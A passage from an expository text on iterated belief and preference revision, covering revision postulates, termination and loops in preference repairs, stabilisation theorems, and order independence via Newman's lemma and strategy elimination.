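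Independence also requires changes when the agent's first choice already has the favoured feature. If the curry had already been the diner's first choice, natural revision would have changed nothing, but the postulate would still have required moving dal above chicken pie. As a reason to accept such changes in beliefs, Friedman and Halpern note that hearing something one already believes can make one believe it more firmly. A preference can become firmer in the same way, for instance when a diner who happened to like the curry best starts to care that it contains no meat.

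### How much the newest preference should count

Lexicographic revision gives the latest input priority over everything before it. Jin and Thielscher object to this with an example. Alice's parents taught her that nobody who tells lies is a good person. After a first date, she decides that Bob is good. A reliable friend then tells her that Bob is a liar, and she accepts this. Under lexicographic revision, she must keep believing that Bob is good and give up what her parents taught her, however firmly she believed it. Jin and Thielscher think it is at least as reasonable for her to change her mind about Bob.

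Booth and Meyer use a similar case about a red animal in a wildlife park. A visitor sees that the animal is red and accepts a local's remark that if it is red, it must be a bird. He then learns that it is not a bird. Lexicographic revision keeps the local's remark and gives up the belief that the animal is red, but the visitor should trust what he saw. Booth and Meyer therefore add another postulate, that a favoured option cannot overtake an option strictly above it unless the favoured option is among the best of its group. Restrained revision is the only rule that satisfies this postulate together with independence, C1 and C2. For the diner, it keeps the pasta above the dal.

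Darwiche and Pearl rejected this extra postulate. In their example, we believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. Persuasive evidence then points to John, and later persuasive evidence points to Mary. Under the postulate, we conclude that Mary acted alone, but Darwiche and Pearl thought we should conclude that both were involved. Booth and Meyer answer that this objection assumes newer information should always take precedence over older, which the wildlife park example shows to be false.

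The rules also disagree about preferences. Suppose someone thinks one pet is the right number and is indifferent between a cat and a dog. She comes to want a cat, and later a dog. Lexicographic revision leaves her wanting both, while natural and restrained revision leave her wanting only a dog. In the murder case, the evidence against John is still there after the evidence against Mary arrives, which is why we might give up the belief in a single culprit. But a wish for a cat may not last once a wish for a dog arrives. If the second wish replaced the first, she wants only a dog. If it came in addition, she has to weigh both wishes against her view that one pet is enough, and the order in which they arrived does not help her do that.

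The examples about witnesses and observers therefore do not settle which rule suits preferences, because they depend on how reliable each source is. The case of Alice transfers better to preferences, because a principle held since childhood can reasonably outweigh a recent enthusiasm, whether the principle concerns what is true or what is worth choosing.

### What counts as one input

Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez objected to C2 with the example of an electric circuit. We start with no information, then learn that the circuit's adder and multiplier are both working, and then learn that the adder is not. Since the second report contradicts the first, C2 requires us to believe what we would have believed if we had never received the first report, so we must forget that the multiplier works.

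Jin and Thielscher reply that C2 treats each input as an indivisible claim. If we learn about the two parts one after the other, independence preserves our belief about the multiplier. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker raised a similar objection in 2009. In his example, an agent believes that the coins in two rooms both landed heads. Two witnesses then report at the same time that the coins landed tails, and the agent believes them. Finally, a more reliable witness says that the first coin landed heads. C2 requires the agent to believe again that the second coin landed heads too, although nobody has disputed the report that it landed tails. The same reply can be made here, since the two reports could count as separate inputs.

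This reply requires the agent to tell whether she has received one input or two, which is harder for preferences than for evidence. Suppose a traveller with no preferences about holidays comes to favour warm, cheap ones, and then decides she would rather avoid the heat. If "warm and cheap" was one input, C2 leaves her indifferent between cheap and expensive holidays in cold places. If "warm" and "cheap" were separate inputs, a rule that satisfies independence makes her favour the cheap ones. Separate witnesses or observations often show how to divide up evidence, but a person who finds that she likes warm, cheap holidays may not know whether she likes two features or one combination.

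Friedman and Halpern make the broader criticism that nobody can judge such postulates without first saying what an input is and how firmly the agent should hold it. They examine in detail the assumption that the agent knows its observations to be true. The agent can then never observe something and later observe the opposite, so C2 never applies. This assumption suits preferences badly, because people do come to favour something and later disfavour it, and the first preference need not have been a mistake.

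They sketch a second answer, in which an observation is weighed against what the agent already believes. In their example, a scientist who is sure that heavy objects fall faster drops two books of different weights from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She would probably not abandon her theory after one trial. Settled preferences might outweigh a sudden craving in the same way. Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision all rule this out, because each puts an option that the input favours at the top, whatever the input is.

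A change of taste may also resemble a change in the world more than a discovery about it. Logicians treat changes in the world separately, as belief update. Guan and colleagues adapt the Darwiche-Pearl postulates to belief update and prove that the counterparts of C1 and C2 each contradict the standard update postulates. Update theory gives each possible world its own order of alternatives, so the result does not directly refute C1 and C2 for a single ranking of preferences. But it does show that not every kind of step-by-step change has to obey them.

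### Whether the ranking holds enough information

In *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (2018), Booth and Chandler object to an assumption that natural, restrained and lexicographic revision share. Under all three, how an agent would respond to each possible single input fully determines what it believes after two inputs. For preferences, this means that two diners who would make the same choice from every possible menu today must still make the same choices after both come to favour vegetarian food.

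Jin and Thielscher's own rule, reinforcement revision, shows how such diners could come apart. It gives each option a number, with 0 for the best, and gives each input a strength m:

- new number of a favoured option = old number − number of the best favoured option
- new number of any other option = old number + m

The first two rows below describe the same diner and differ only in the strength of the input. The third describes someone with the same ranking who dislikes chicken pie and dal much more.

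| Numbers for a, b, c, d | Strength m | New numbers | New ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1, 0, 3, 1 | b, then a and d tied, then c |
| 0, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 2, 0, 4, 1 | b, d, a, c |
| 0, 1, 5, 5 | 1 | 1, 0, 6, 4 | b, a, d, c |

The rule satisfies C1, C2 and independence however strong the preferences are, and here it produces every outcome those postulates allow. The restrained revision result suits a mild new preference that conflicts with a strong old one, and the lexicographic result suits the opposite case.

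This objection applies fully to preferences, since strength of preference is as familiar as strength of belief. Haret and Wallner's order of firmness supplied similar information for a single repair, but reinforcement revision also produces the numbers for the next step. Each time the same input arrives, reinforcement revision adds its strength to the total, and the justification for this does depend on treating inputs as evidence. Jin and Thielscher recommend it for independent sources that report the same thing, but wanting a vegetarian meal on three successive days does not obviously amount to three separate reasons to want one.

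Booth and Chandler use only orderings. They first adjust the ranking by a milder revision that need not put the favoured options on top, then apply natural revision to the result. This gives a family of rules that includes both restrained and lexicographic revision.

### A proposal with only one possible result

Meng, Long and colleagues (2025) object in *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* that existing postulates allow too many rules. If several AI agents manage a city's traffic and start with the same beliefs, they must respond to new information identically or their plans will clash. The proposed solution is to represent both an agent's state and the new information as belief algebras, which compare sets of options as well as single options and can leave some unranked.

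When the old state and the input are both complete rankings, the new ranking takes priority and the old one breaks its ties. For example, if the old ranking has 1 and 2 tied for first and 3 and 4 tied below them, and the new one has 2 and 4 tied for first and 1 and 3 tied below them, the result is 2, 4, 1, 3.

An input such as "vegetarian dishes are better" is not a complete ranking. For such cases, Meng and colleagues add two postulates. The first allows the result to contain only comparisons that would also hold if both the old state and the input were filled out to complete rankings. The second requires the agent to keep as much of its old state and the input as the first allows. They prove that these two, together with four more basic postulates, allow exactly one result for any state and input.

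For the diner, the upper limit is the lexicographic ranking b, d, a, c. Her old preference for pasta over dal is not in that ranking, so she loses it. She does not gain the opposite preference, because neither her old ranking nor the input contains or implies it. She ends up ranking the curry above everything else and the pasta above the pie, with the dal unranked against either. All four rankings allowed by the Darwiche-Pearl postulates share exactly these strict preferences.

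The procedure thus reaches a unique result partly by leaving undecided what those postulates don't settle. For an agent that can tolerate gaps in its preferences, this may be more honest than ranking dal by a convention. But if only dal and chicken pie are left, the diner has no preference between them, even though she has just come to favour vegetarian food. Jin and Thielscher proposed independence for this kind of case.

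The traffic example also doesn't support this rule in particular. Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision each return a single result too, so agents that agreed on any one of them would stay aligned. The agents could also compute that result more easily, since the running time of Meng and colleagues' algorithm grows exponentially with the number of options.

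## Testing whether the repairs come to an end

An agent with a rule for every repair may still go on repairing forever. The simplest case to test has finitely many options, and the current ranking alone determines the next repair. Four options allow 75 rankings, including those with ties, so within 75 repairs the agent either stops or returns to a ranking it has already held. If it returns, it repeats the same sequence of repairs forever.

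The agent can therefore run the sequence and record each ranking. If a ranking repeats, the process is in a loop. The record can grow long, since ten options allow more than 102 million rankings. An agent with little memory can instead run two copies of the process, one making two repairs for each repair the other makes. If the process loops, both copies will eventually be at the same ranking at the same time.

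The same argument applies to an agent that still has cycles, although it holds a list of comparisons rather than a ranking. With four options there are six pairs, and in each pair the agent can prefer either option, hold a tie or have a gap, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible lists.

The argument works only if the recorded state includes everything that influences the next repair. Under reinforcement revision, for example, the agent keeps a number for each dish, where 0 is best. Suppose a diner starts with pasta at 0, curry at 1, and pie and dal at 2, and favours the vegetarian dishes, curry and dal, with strength 1 every day. Her ranking becomes curry, dal, pasta, pie on the second day and never changes again, but the numbers for pasta and pie keep rising, so her full state never repeats. If dal had started at 11, her ranking would have stayed the same from the first day to the seventh and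 then begun to change, so a week without change does not prove that a ranking has settled.

Sadzik (2006), in *Exploring the Iterated Update Universe*, found a similar split in a model of several agents who learn about facts and about one another's knowledge. When the same event about plain facts keeps repeating, every statement in the model's language eventually becomes permanently true or false, but the model can still pass through infinitely many states.

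### Removing, adding and reversing comparisons

Repair always ends if the agent only deletes comparisons or only fills gaps. Each deletion leaves the agent with fewer comparisons, so an agent with four options, which form six pairs, can make at most six repairs. An agent that only fills gaps can make at most as many repairs as it has gaps. An agent that does both can loop. It might delete its preference for a over b to break a cycle, then have to choose between a and b, recall why it preferred a, and restore that preference, which brings back the cycle.

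Deletion also stops when the agent rules out whole options for good, which corresponds to learning something with certainty. *Learning by Questions and Answers* (Smets, 2012) describes this as a process that contracts until it reaches a fixed point. But such an agent cannot undo a mistake. A tenant who strikes a flat off her list in a bad mood will never move into it. *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* (van Benthem and Smets, 2015) reports a related result about learners who receive finitely many false observations, all later corrected. A learner who deletes possibilities can then miss a truth that lexicographic revision would find.

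Reversals give no such guarantee, as the earlier example with four options shows. The agent prefers a to b and c, b to c and d, c to d, and d to a. Suppose it notices that it prefers a to c, c to d, and d to a, and breaks this cycle by reversing its preference for a over c. This creates a new cycle, in which it prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. If it breaks the new cycle by reversing its preference for c over a, it returns to its original preferences.

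An obvious remedy is to forbid the agent from reversing the same pair twice. The process then has to stop, but it can stop while a cycle remains. Suppose an agent with five options prefers a to b, b to c, c to a, c to d, d to b, a to e, and e to c. Its other comparisons do not affect the example.

| Cycle that the agent notices | Comparison that it reverses |
|---|---|
| a over b, b over c, c over a | a over b |
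| b over c, c over d, d over b | b over c |
| c over a, a over e, e over c | c over a |

The agent now prefers b to a, a to c, and c to b, which is a cycle. It has already reversed all three of these comparisons, so it is not allowed to reverse any of them again.

### A rule based on counting wins

A better way to guarantee that the repairs end is to find a whole number that cannot fall below zero and allow only repairs that lower it. If the agent strictly prefers one option in every pair, the number of three-option cycles can serve as this number.

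Counting only three-option cycles is enough because every longer cycle contains one. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and the cycle continues through other options back to a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a three-option cycle. If a beats c, leaving out b gives a cycle one option shorter. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

Now suppose the agent reverses "x over y". It creates a new cycle for each option between the two, meaning each option that x beats and that beats y. It removes a cycle for each option that y beats and that beats x. To compare these two numbers, let an option's wins be the number of options it beats:

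- wins(x) = 1 (for y) + the options that both x and y beat + the cycles created
- wins(y) = the options that both x and y beat + the cycles removed

Subtracting one line from the other gives the effect of the reversal:

change in the number of three-option cycles = wins(x) − wins(y) − 1

If the loser, y, has at least as many wins as x, the reversal therefore lowers the number of cycles by at least one. Every three-option cycle contains such a comparison, because otherwise each option in the cycle would have more wins than the option it beats, and so more wins than itself.

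In the example with four options, a and b have two wins each, and c and d have one each.

| Comparison to reverse | Calculation | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 | yes |
| a over c | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 | no |
| b over c | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 | no |
| b over d | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 | no |
| c over d | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | yes |
| d over a | 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 | yes |

The rule excludes the reversal of "a over c" that began the loop, and reversing "d over a" lowers the count most.

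The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out the largest possible number of three-option cycles in 1940, as part of a method for measuring how consistent a judge's comparisons are. For n options the maximum is:

- (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd
- (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even

This is also the largest number of repairs the agent can need. It is 2 for four options, 40 for ten and 41,650 for a hundred. The figure for ten comes from counting the trios without a cycle. Ten options form 120 trios, and in each trio without a cycle, one option beats the other two. An option that beats five others therefore accounts for 10 of these trios, one for each pair it beats, and an option that beats four accounts for 6. The total is smallest when the 45 wins are spread as evenly as possible, with five options winning five times and five winning four times. That gives 5 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 80 trios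 without a cycle and leaves 40 with one.

The rule ensures that the agent finishes, but it may change more than necessary. If the agent with four options reverses "c over d", one cycle remains and it needs a second reversal, whereas reversing "d over a" would have been enough. The final ranking can also depend on which of the allowed reversals it picks.

An agent that reverses comparisons at random will also finish, with probability one. Each time it picks one of the three comparisons in a cycle, it has at least a one-in-three chance of picking one that the rule allows. Four options have at most two three-option cycles, so any two successive repairs have at least a one-in-nine chance of removing them all. The agent may go round the loop between "a over c" and "c over a" a few times before it finishes.

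An agent needs a different rule in two situations. In the first, it insists on keeping a particular comparison, perhaps because it is new, but that comparison may be the only one in some cycle that the rule allows it to reverse. In the second, the agent has not compared every pair of options. If it prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to a, but has never compared a with c or b with d, it has a four-option cycle even though the count of three-option cycles is already zero.

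Both agents can choose a reference ranking, a strict order of the options, in advance and reverse only comparisons that contradict it. No ranking agrees with every comparison in a cycle, so each cycle contains at least one that the agent may reverse. Each reversal lowers the number of contradictions by one, so the repairs must end. The agent in the original example needs one repair with the reference ranking a, b, c, d and at most five with d, c, b, a. An agent can protect a comparison by choosing a reference ranking that agrees with it. However, any reference ranking, even an alphabetical one, guarantees that the repairs end, so the guarantee gives no reason to trust the result.

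### Endless revision without cycles

Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision start from a ranking and return a ranking, so they never leave the agent with a cycle of preferences. But the sequence of rankings can loop. Baltag and Smets (2011) show this in *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth* with a pollster, Charles, who wonders how a voter, Mary, will vote. He thinks she is most likely to vote Democrat, less likely to abstain, and least likely to vote Republican, which is what she will in fact do.

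Charles keeps hearing a rumour that either Mary will vote Republican or he is wrong about whether she will vote Democrat. The rumour is true each time he hears it. He revises by natural revision, which moves only the best of the favoured outcomes to the top.

| Rumours heard so far | Charles's ranking | Outcomes that fit the rumour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Democrat, abstain, Republican | abstain, Republican |
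| 1 | abstain, Democrat, Republican | Democrat, Republican |
| 2 | Democrat, abstain, Republican | abstain, Republican |

After two rounds his ranking is back where it started, so he will swap the first two outcomes forever. Voting Republican fits the rumour each time, but another outcome that fits always ranks higher, so natural revision never moves it. Restrained revision loops in the same way, because it differs from natural revision only when there are ties, and these rankings have none.

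The loop can also arise without a statement about Charles's own beliefs. Suppose a flat-hunter ranks a quiet, dark flat first, a bright, noisy one second, and a quiet, bright one on the edge of town third. She comes to favour bright flats, then quiet ones, and keeps alternating. Under natural revision, she swaps the first two flats forever and never puts the third on top, although only the third is both quiet and bright. Under lexicographic revision, which moves all favoured options above the rest, the third flat reaches the top after two repairs and stays there, while the other two keep swapping places below it.

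Lexicographic revision also ends Charles's loop. The same rumour changes his ordering to abstain, Republican, Democrat, and then to Republican, Democrat, abstain, after which repeating it changes nothing. But in another of Baltag and Smets's examples, even this rule keeps changing his ordering forever. Charles now hears that if he learned for certain that Mary would not vote Republican, he would be wrong about whether she votes Democrat. This statement also counts as true if she does vote Republican, because nobody could then truthfully tell him that she won't.

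| Times heard | Charles's ranking | Outcomes that fit the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Democrat, abstain, Republican | abstain, Republican |
| 1 | abstain, Republican, Democrat | Democrat, Republican |
| 2 | Republican, Democrat, abstain | abstain, Republican |
| 3 | Republican, abstain, Democrat | Democrat, Republican |
| 4 | Republican, Democrat, abstain | abstain, Republican |

From the second round on, he correctly believes that Mary will vote Republican, but the lower two outcomes keep changing places. For preferences, this would mean that the agent's first choice has settled but its second choice has not. Whether that matters depends on how often the first choice is unavailable.

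### When the first choice must settle

According to Baltag and Smets's stabilisation theorem, if an agent revises lexicographically by an endless series of true statements, the set of outcomes it finds most plausible stops changing after finitely many steps. The theorem depends on the real outcome fitting every one of these statements, so it applies to preferences only if there is at least one option that every repair favours.

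To prove this, let s be an option that every repair favours, and consider the group of options that rank at least as high as s, including s itself.

1. No option can join this group. Options that the repair does not favour fall below s, and those that it does favour keep their order relative to s.
2. The group loses every member that a repair does not favour. Since it is finite and always contains s, it must eventually stop shrinking.
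3. From then on, every repair favours the whole group, so the order within it no longer changes.
4. The agent's first choices always belong to the group, since anything ranked above s is in it. They therefore stop changing too.

The argument also limits how often the first choice can change. The first choice changes only when the group loses a member, so it changes at most once for each option, other than s, that starts level with s or above it. Charles began with two outcomes above Republican, and his top outcome changed twice.

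Under natural revision, no option can join the group either, but the group need not shrink. An option that the repair does not favour can stay above s as long as another favoured option ranks higher than s. This is how the flat on the edge of town remains last. According to Baltag and Smets, the more an agent tries to preserve its old ranking, the harder it can be to reach the truth, even from true information. Preferences may have no truth to reach, but keeping repairs small can still make it harder to reach a settled result.

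The theorem does not guarantee that s will come first, because another option that every repair favours may have started above it, in which case it stays there. If s is the only such option, the rest of the group eventually drops out and s becomes the sole first choice. The theorem also holds if finitely many repairs fail to favour s, because the proof can begin after the last of them.

Baltag and Smets add that the whole ranking eventually stops changing if the agent keeps revising by the same statement and that statement refers only to the agent's current beliefs, not to what the agent would believe if it learned something else. In terms of preferences, the options a repair favours may depend on the agent's first choices but not on its lower ranks. Once the first choices have settled, each repair favours the same options, and repeating a lexicographic revision by the same options changes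 nothing. Charles's second statement breaks this condition because it depends on which of the lower two outcomes he ranks higher.

### Repairs that depend on the agent's own preferences

A repair prompted by a conflict in an agent's own preferences resembles Charles's rumour. The outcomes that fit the rumour depend on what Charles believes when he hears it. Similarly, the rule "break the first cycle you find" does not specify which comparison to reverse, so an agent following it can reverse "a over c" today and "c over a" tomorrow. By contrast, Smets notes that learning the same plain fact again adds nothing.

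The resemblance is incomplete because Mary's actual vote guarantees that at least one outcome fits every true statement Charles hears, while an agent repairing its preferences has no such guarantee. The theorem also concerns a single ranking, which an agent with cyclic preferences does not yet have.

An agent can take in a single comparison by ranking whole rankings, which removes the second difficulty. A complete ranking then takes the role of s, and the condition is that some ranking satisfies every comparison the agent takes in, which means the new comparisons must not form a cycle among themselves. The earlier sequence of c over a, c over b, and b over a meets this condition because the ranking c-b-a satisfies all three. The loop through "c over a" and "a over c" does not, because no strict ranking satisfies both.

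Unlike Charles, an agent that repairs its own conflicts can see, once its last cycle is gone, that nothing remains to trigger another repair. Baltag and Smets point out that an agent who revises lexicographically may never know that its beliefs have settled, even after they have become completely true, because for all it knows the next input could change them again.

### Inputs that keep contradicting one another

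If an agent keeps learning p, then not-p, then p again, and accepts each input, its beliefs will alternate forever. Smets finds this unsurprising, since someone who receives contradictory reports is not really learning. But contradictory inputs are ordinary for preferences, because people want company in one mood and solitude in another. If an agent's moods keep alternating, its preferences will never settle under a rule that always ranks the latest favourites highest.

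Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny (2026), in *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change*, argue that a single false report can mislead an agent that must accept its latest input, even after hundreds of true reports. They therefore drop this requirement and use a gradual rule that gives each possibility a number, with the lowest number for the most plausible. Each input adds a fixed amount to the number of every possibility that does not fit it.

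Suppose an agent alternately wants solitude and company. Company starts at 0 and solitude at 3, the lower number ranks first, and the fixed amount is 1. A wish for solitude raises company to 1, and the next wish for company raises solitude to 4. Company's lead moves between two and three points, so company stays first. With a fixed amount of 4, the first wish for solitude would reverse the ranking and the next wish for company would restore it, so the agent would be back in a loop.

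Schwind and his co-authors prove that a class of such gradual rules converges on the truth if the sequence contains enough correct inputs. Individual inputs can be false, but the true possibility must be more likely to fit each one than any other given possibility is. Each possibility's number grows with the inputs it fails to fit. The true possibility's number grows more slowly than the others, so it eventually becomes the lowest and stays there, even if it started higher. In their experiments, fairly short sequences were typically enough for convergence.

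For preferences, the corresponding condition is that new wishes favour one option more often than any other over the long run. This is weaker than the condition in Baltag and Smets's theorem, which requires every repair to favour the same option. It still excludes tastes that keep drifting, where last year's most frequent favourite doesn't predict next year's. The rule also counts each wish as another vote, which makes more sense for repeated observations than for repeated cravings.

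### Agents made of several parts

A household or a committee can have preferences too, and its members may revise them in response to one another. In *Belief Revision Games*, Schwind, Inoue and colleagues study groups of this kind, although the members hold beliefs instead of rankings of options. At each step, every member revises its beliefs in light of what the members it listens to believe. The model has only finitely many sets of beliefs, so the counting argument from the simplest case applies, and every member's beliefs eventually repeat in a loop. The group is stable if every member's beliefs always end up no longer changing.

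Even two members can loop if each adopts the other's view. Suppose one partner prefers the sea to the mountains for a holiday, and the other prefers the mountains. If they defer to each other simultaneously, they swap preferences, then swap back at the next step. They would agree after the first revision if they took turns.

The model includes six policies, ranging from following only the views of others to keeping one's own beliefs and accepting only what is compatible with them. The two most stubborn policies always lead to a stable group, because members only add detail to their beliefs and can do so only finitely many times. But these members will not give up a belief even when everyone they listen to agrees on an alternative. The other four policies cannot guarantee stability if the method for combining views meets some basic requirements.

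A group can avoid this problem if influence never runs in a circle, so that no member indirectly listens to itself. Members who listen to no one never change their beliefs. Members who listen only to these receive the same input at every step, and once they have settled, the members who listen to them can settle too. The paper proves that such groups become stable under all six policies, given some further conditions on how members combine views.

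Stability is also easier to reach if the members all respond to the same outside inputs instead of to one another. Van Benthem and Smets state the stabilisation theorem for groups whose members all receive the same true announcements. If a household revises lexicographically, and there is at least one holiday that every new consideration favours, each member's first choice must eventually settle. If several holidays meet this condition, the members may still settle on different ones, because they can start with different rankings.

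## Testing whether the order of repairs changes the result

A rule can guarantee that the repairs end and still allow several endpoints. The agent then needs to know whether its final ranking depends on which conflict it noticed first.

### Six endpoints from the same six comparisons

In the example with four options, the agent prefers a to b and c, b to c and d, c to d, and d to a. The win-counting rule lets it reverse a preference only if the losing option has at least as many wins as the winning one, so it can begin by reversing d over a, a over b, or c over d.

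If the agent reverses its preference for d over a, one reversal removes every cycle and leaves the ranking a-b-c-d. If it reverses its preference for a over b instead, b beats everything, but a still beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. Among a, c and d, each option has one win, so the rule allows any of the three reversals. If the agent then reverses its preference for c over d, it ends with b-d-a-c after two reversals, and a, its original favourite among a, b and c, is now third.

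| First reversal | Second reversal | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| d over a | none needed | a-b-c-d |
| a over b | d over a | b-a-c-d |
| a over b | a over c | b-c-d-a |
| a over b | c over d | b-d-a-c |
| c over d | a over b | b-d-a-c |
| c over d | b over d | d-a-b-c |
| c over d | d over a | a-b-d-c |

The seven routes lead to six rankings. An agent that picks at random among the allowed reversals ends with a on top four times in nine, b four times in nine, and d once in nine. All six rankings share only one comparison, b over c, so c cannot come first.

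None of the six rankings contains a cycle, so the agent can't tell from its final ranking alone whether it could have done better. It has to check the rankings against its original list to find that a-b-c-d contradicts one comparison and each of the other five contradicts two.

This agent would reach a-b-c-d if it always made the reversal that removes the most cycles. But that rule does not select a reversal for an agent that prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Each of the three reversals removes the only cycle, and they lead to a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Renaming the options can turn any of these rankings into any other while leaving the cycle unchanged, so a rule that ignores the options' names has no basis for choosing one. The agent must use more information, choose arbitrarily, or give up ranking all three strictly.

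### A test that looks at pairs of repairs

With four options, we can list every route. With more options the list soon becomes too long, but a result that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman proved in 1942 makes a full list unnecessary. Newman's lemma says that every starting state has exactly one endpoint if two conditions hold:

1. Every sequence of repairs stops.
2. Whenever an agent could make either of two repairs next, further repairs can lead from both results to a common state.

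The second condition, weak confluence, applies only to repairs available at the same moment, although bringing their results back together may take several steps.

*Direct Proofs of Order Independence* (Apt, 2010) gives a short proof that, under these conditions, each state has only one endpoint. Call a state ambiguous if it has at least two endpoints, and suppose one route from an ambiguous state ends at X and another ends at a different endpoint, Y. By weak confluence, the states after the first step of each route can both reach some common state, which has an endpoint Z. Since X and Y differ, Z must differ from at least one of them. If Z differs from X, the state after the first step toward X can reach both X and Z, so it is ambiguous too. The same argument applies if Z differs from Y. Every ambiguous state can therefore lead to another in one step, so the agent could go on repairing forever,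 which the first condition rules out.

The lemma fails without that first condition. Suppose a flat-hunter keeps wavering between two flats. At any moment, she can either sign for the one she currently favours or change her mind. If she changes her mind, she can change it back and sign for the original flat, so both steps can still lead to the same result. But she may still end up in either flat.

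The agent with four options fails the second condition. Reversing d over a immediately produces the ranking a-b-c-d. If the agent reverses a over b first, it can no longer reach that ranking, because b then has three wins and a has one, so the rule forbids putting a back over b. Reversing c over d first also puts a-b-c-d out of reach. Reversing a over b and reversing c over d do meet the condition as a pair, since the agent can do them in either order and arrive at b-d-a-c. But that isn't enough to make the result independent of order, because after either of those steps the agent has three possible repairs, each leading to a different endpoint.

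### Why removing bad strategies can be safe

Game theorists have studied a similar process for simplifying games, where they repeatedly remove strategies that a player has no reason to use. A strategy is strictly dominated if the player has another strategy that does better whatever the other players do. It is weakly dominated if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

In a finite game, the order in which you remove strictly dominated strategies doesn't affect which strategies remain, but the order can matter when you remove weakly dominated ones. In the following game, Ann chooses a row and Ben a column. Each cell gives Ann's payoff, then Ben's.

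| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If we remove Top first, Right becomes at least as good for Ben as Left, and better if Ann plays Bottom, so we then remove Left and Ann gets 2. If we remove Bottom first, Left becomes the better column for Ben, so we remove Right and Ann gets 1.

Apt explains the difference with a property called heredity. A rule for removing strategies is hereditary if any strategy we could remove now, but keep, can still be removed after the next step. Strict dominance is hereditary in finite games because every strictly dominated strategy is beaten by an undominated one, which remains after the step. Weak dominance is not hereditary, since once Top and Left are gone, Bottom is as good as Middle and we can no longer remove Bottom.

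Apt proves that heredity guarantees a single outcome. If we remove only some of the dominated strategies, heredity lets us remove the rest in the next step and reach the same game as if we had removed them all at once. Whichever strategies we remove first, we can therefore still reach the same game, and by Newman's lemma, the final outcome is unique. If two rules are hereditary, so is the stricter rule that removes only what both would remove. If two rules merely have unique outcomes, the combined rule is not guaranteed to have one.

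The corresponding test for preferences is whether a repair that the agent may make now remains available after it makes a different one. Repairs of a cycle usually fail this test, because breaking the cycle in one place removes the reason to break it anywhere else. For example, the agent with four options may at first reverse its preference for a over b, but it may not do so after reversing d over a, because no cycle is left. Removing strictly dominated strategies passes the corresponding test, since a strategy that is strictly dominated remains so after another is removed.

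An agent can pass the test by judging every repair by the original list. Apt's "global" dominance similarly compares a strategy with all the strategies in the original game, including those already removed. The agent could start by marking every comparison that belongs to a cycle, then delete the marked ones in any order. The result would always be the same, but in the example all six comparisons belong to a cycle, so the agent would have no preferences left.

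The order of repairs can change the endpoint without changing anything that matters. Apt (2004), in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, considers duplicate strategies, which give every player the same payoffs whichever one is played. The order of removal determines which duplicate survives, but the remaining games differ only in the names of the strategies. An agent should likewise check whether its possible endpoints differ in any way it cares about before worrying about path dependence.

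### Revisions that can trade places

An agent that takes in new preferences one after another can test pairs of them directly to see whether their order matters. Under lexicographic revision, which moves all favoured options above the rest, the latest revision takes priority, and earlier ones only order the options it ranks equally. This rule, which *Can we forget how we learned?* (Liberatore, 2024) sets out formally, is enough to work out when two revisions can be swapped without changing the result.

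Suppose the agent comes to favour the options in a set A and those in a set B. Whatever the order, options in both sets come first and options in neither come last. The order affects only the options in between:

- A, then B: options only in B rank above options only in A.
- B, then A: options only in A rank above options only in B.

The two results are the same if either of these middle groups is empty, and differ otherwise. Two lexicographic revisions therefore commute, meaning their order makes no difference, exactly when one favoured set contains the other.

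The diner ranks anchovy pasta first, bean curry second, and chicken pie and dal tied for last. Suppose dal is the only vegan dish. If she comes to favour vegetarian dishes and then vegan ones, she ends with dal, curry, pasta, pie, and the reverse order gives the same ranking. Order does matter if the two changes are favouring vegetarian dishes and favouring quick ones, where the quick dishes are the pasta and the curry. If she favours vegetarian dishes first, she ends with curry, pasta, dal, pie. If she favours quick dishes first, she ends with curry, dal, pasta, pie.

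She orders the curry either way, because it is both quick and vegetarian. In general, if some option belongs to every favoured set, the order of lexicographic revisions does not affect the first choice, even if it affects the lower ranks. An agent that only needs a first choice can therefore tolerate many revisions that do not commute.

Natural and restrained revision are more sensitive to order than lexicographic revision. If the diner first comes to favour vegetarian dishes and then vegan ones, both rules give dal, curry, pasta, pie. If she favours vegan dishes first, dal moves to the top. Since dal is also vegetarian, the second revision changes nothing, and she ends with dal, pasta, curry, pie. Both rules make smaller changes at each step than lexicographic revision, which gives the same result in either order in this case.

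### Withdrawals that can trade places

Withdrawals can also interfere with each other. In the earlier example, an agent that ranked a over b over c lost all its preferences by withdrawing a over c and then a over b. If it withdraws a over b first, it doesn't have to delete anything else, because no option ranks between a and b. It can then withdraw a over c and keep b over c.

Alechina and colleagues look for sets of withdrawals that avoid this problem, and call these sets uncoupled. In the simplest case, a set of strict preferences is uncoupled if no option appears in more than one of them. They argue that no two of these withdrawals need to delete the same comparison, so the agent can make them in any order. The running time then grows only with the number of withdrawals times the number of options.

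The order of repairs can change the result even when the two preferences being withdrawn share no option. Suppose an agent ranks a over b over c over d, and wants to withdraw a over c and b over d. If it starts with a over c, the algorithm also deletes b over c. That removes the route from b to d through c, so withdrawing b over d requires no further deletion, and the agent loses three preferences in all. If it starts with b over d, the algorithm also deletes c over d. Withdrawing a over c still requires deleting b over c, so the agent loses four.

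Order matters here because the two pairs overlap, with b between a and c, and c between b and d, so deleting b over c helps with both withdrawals. If the pairs lie apart in the ranking, or one lies entirely inside the other, the algorithm deletes the same comparisons in either order. An agent with a strict ranking can therefore swap two withdrawals without changing the result if they share no option and their pairs do not overlap in this way.

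### Priorities that do not depend on dates

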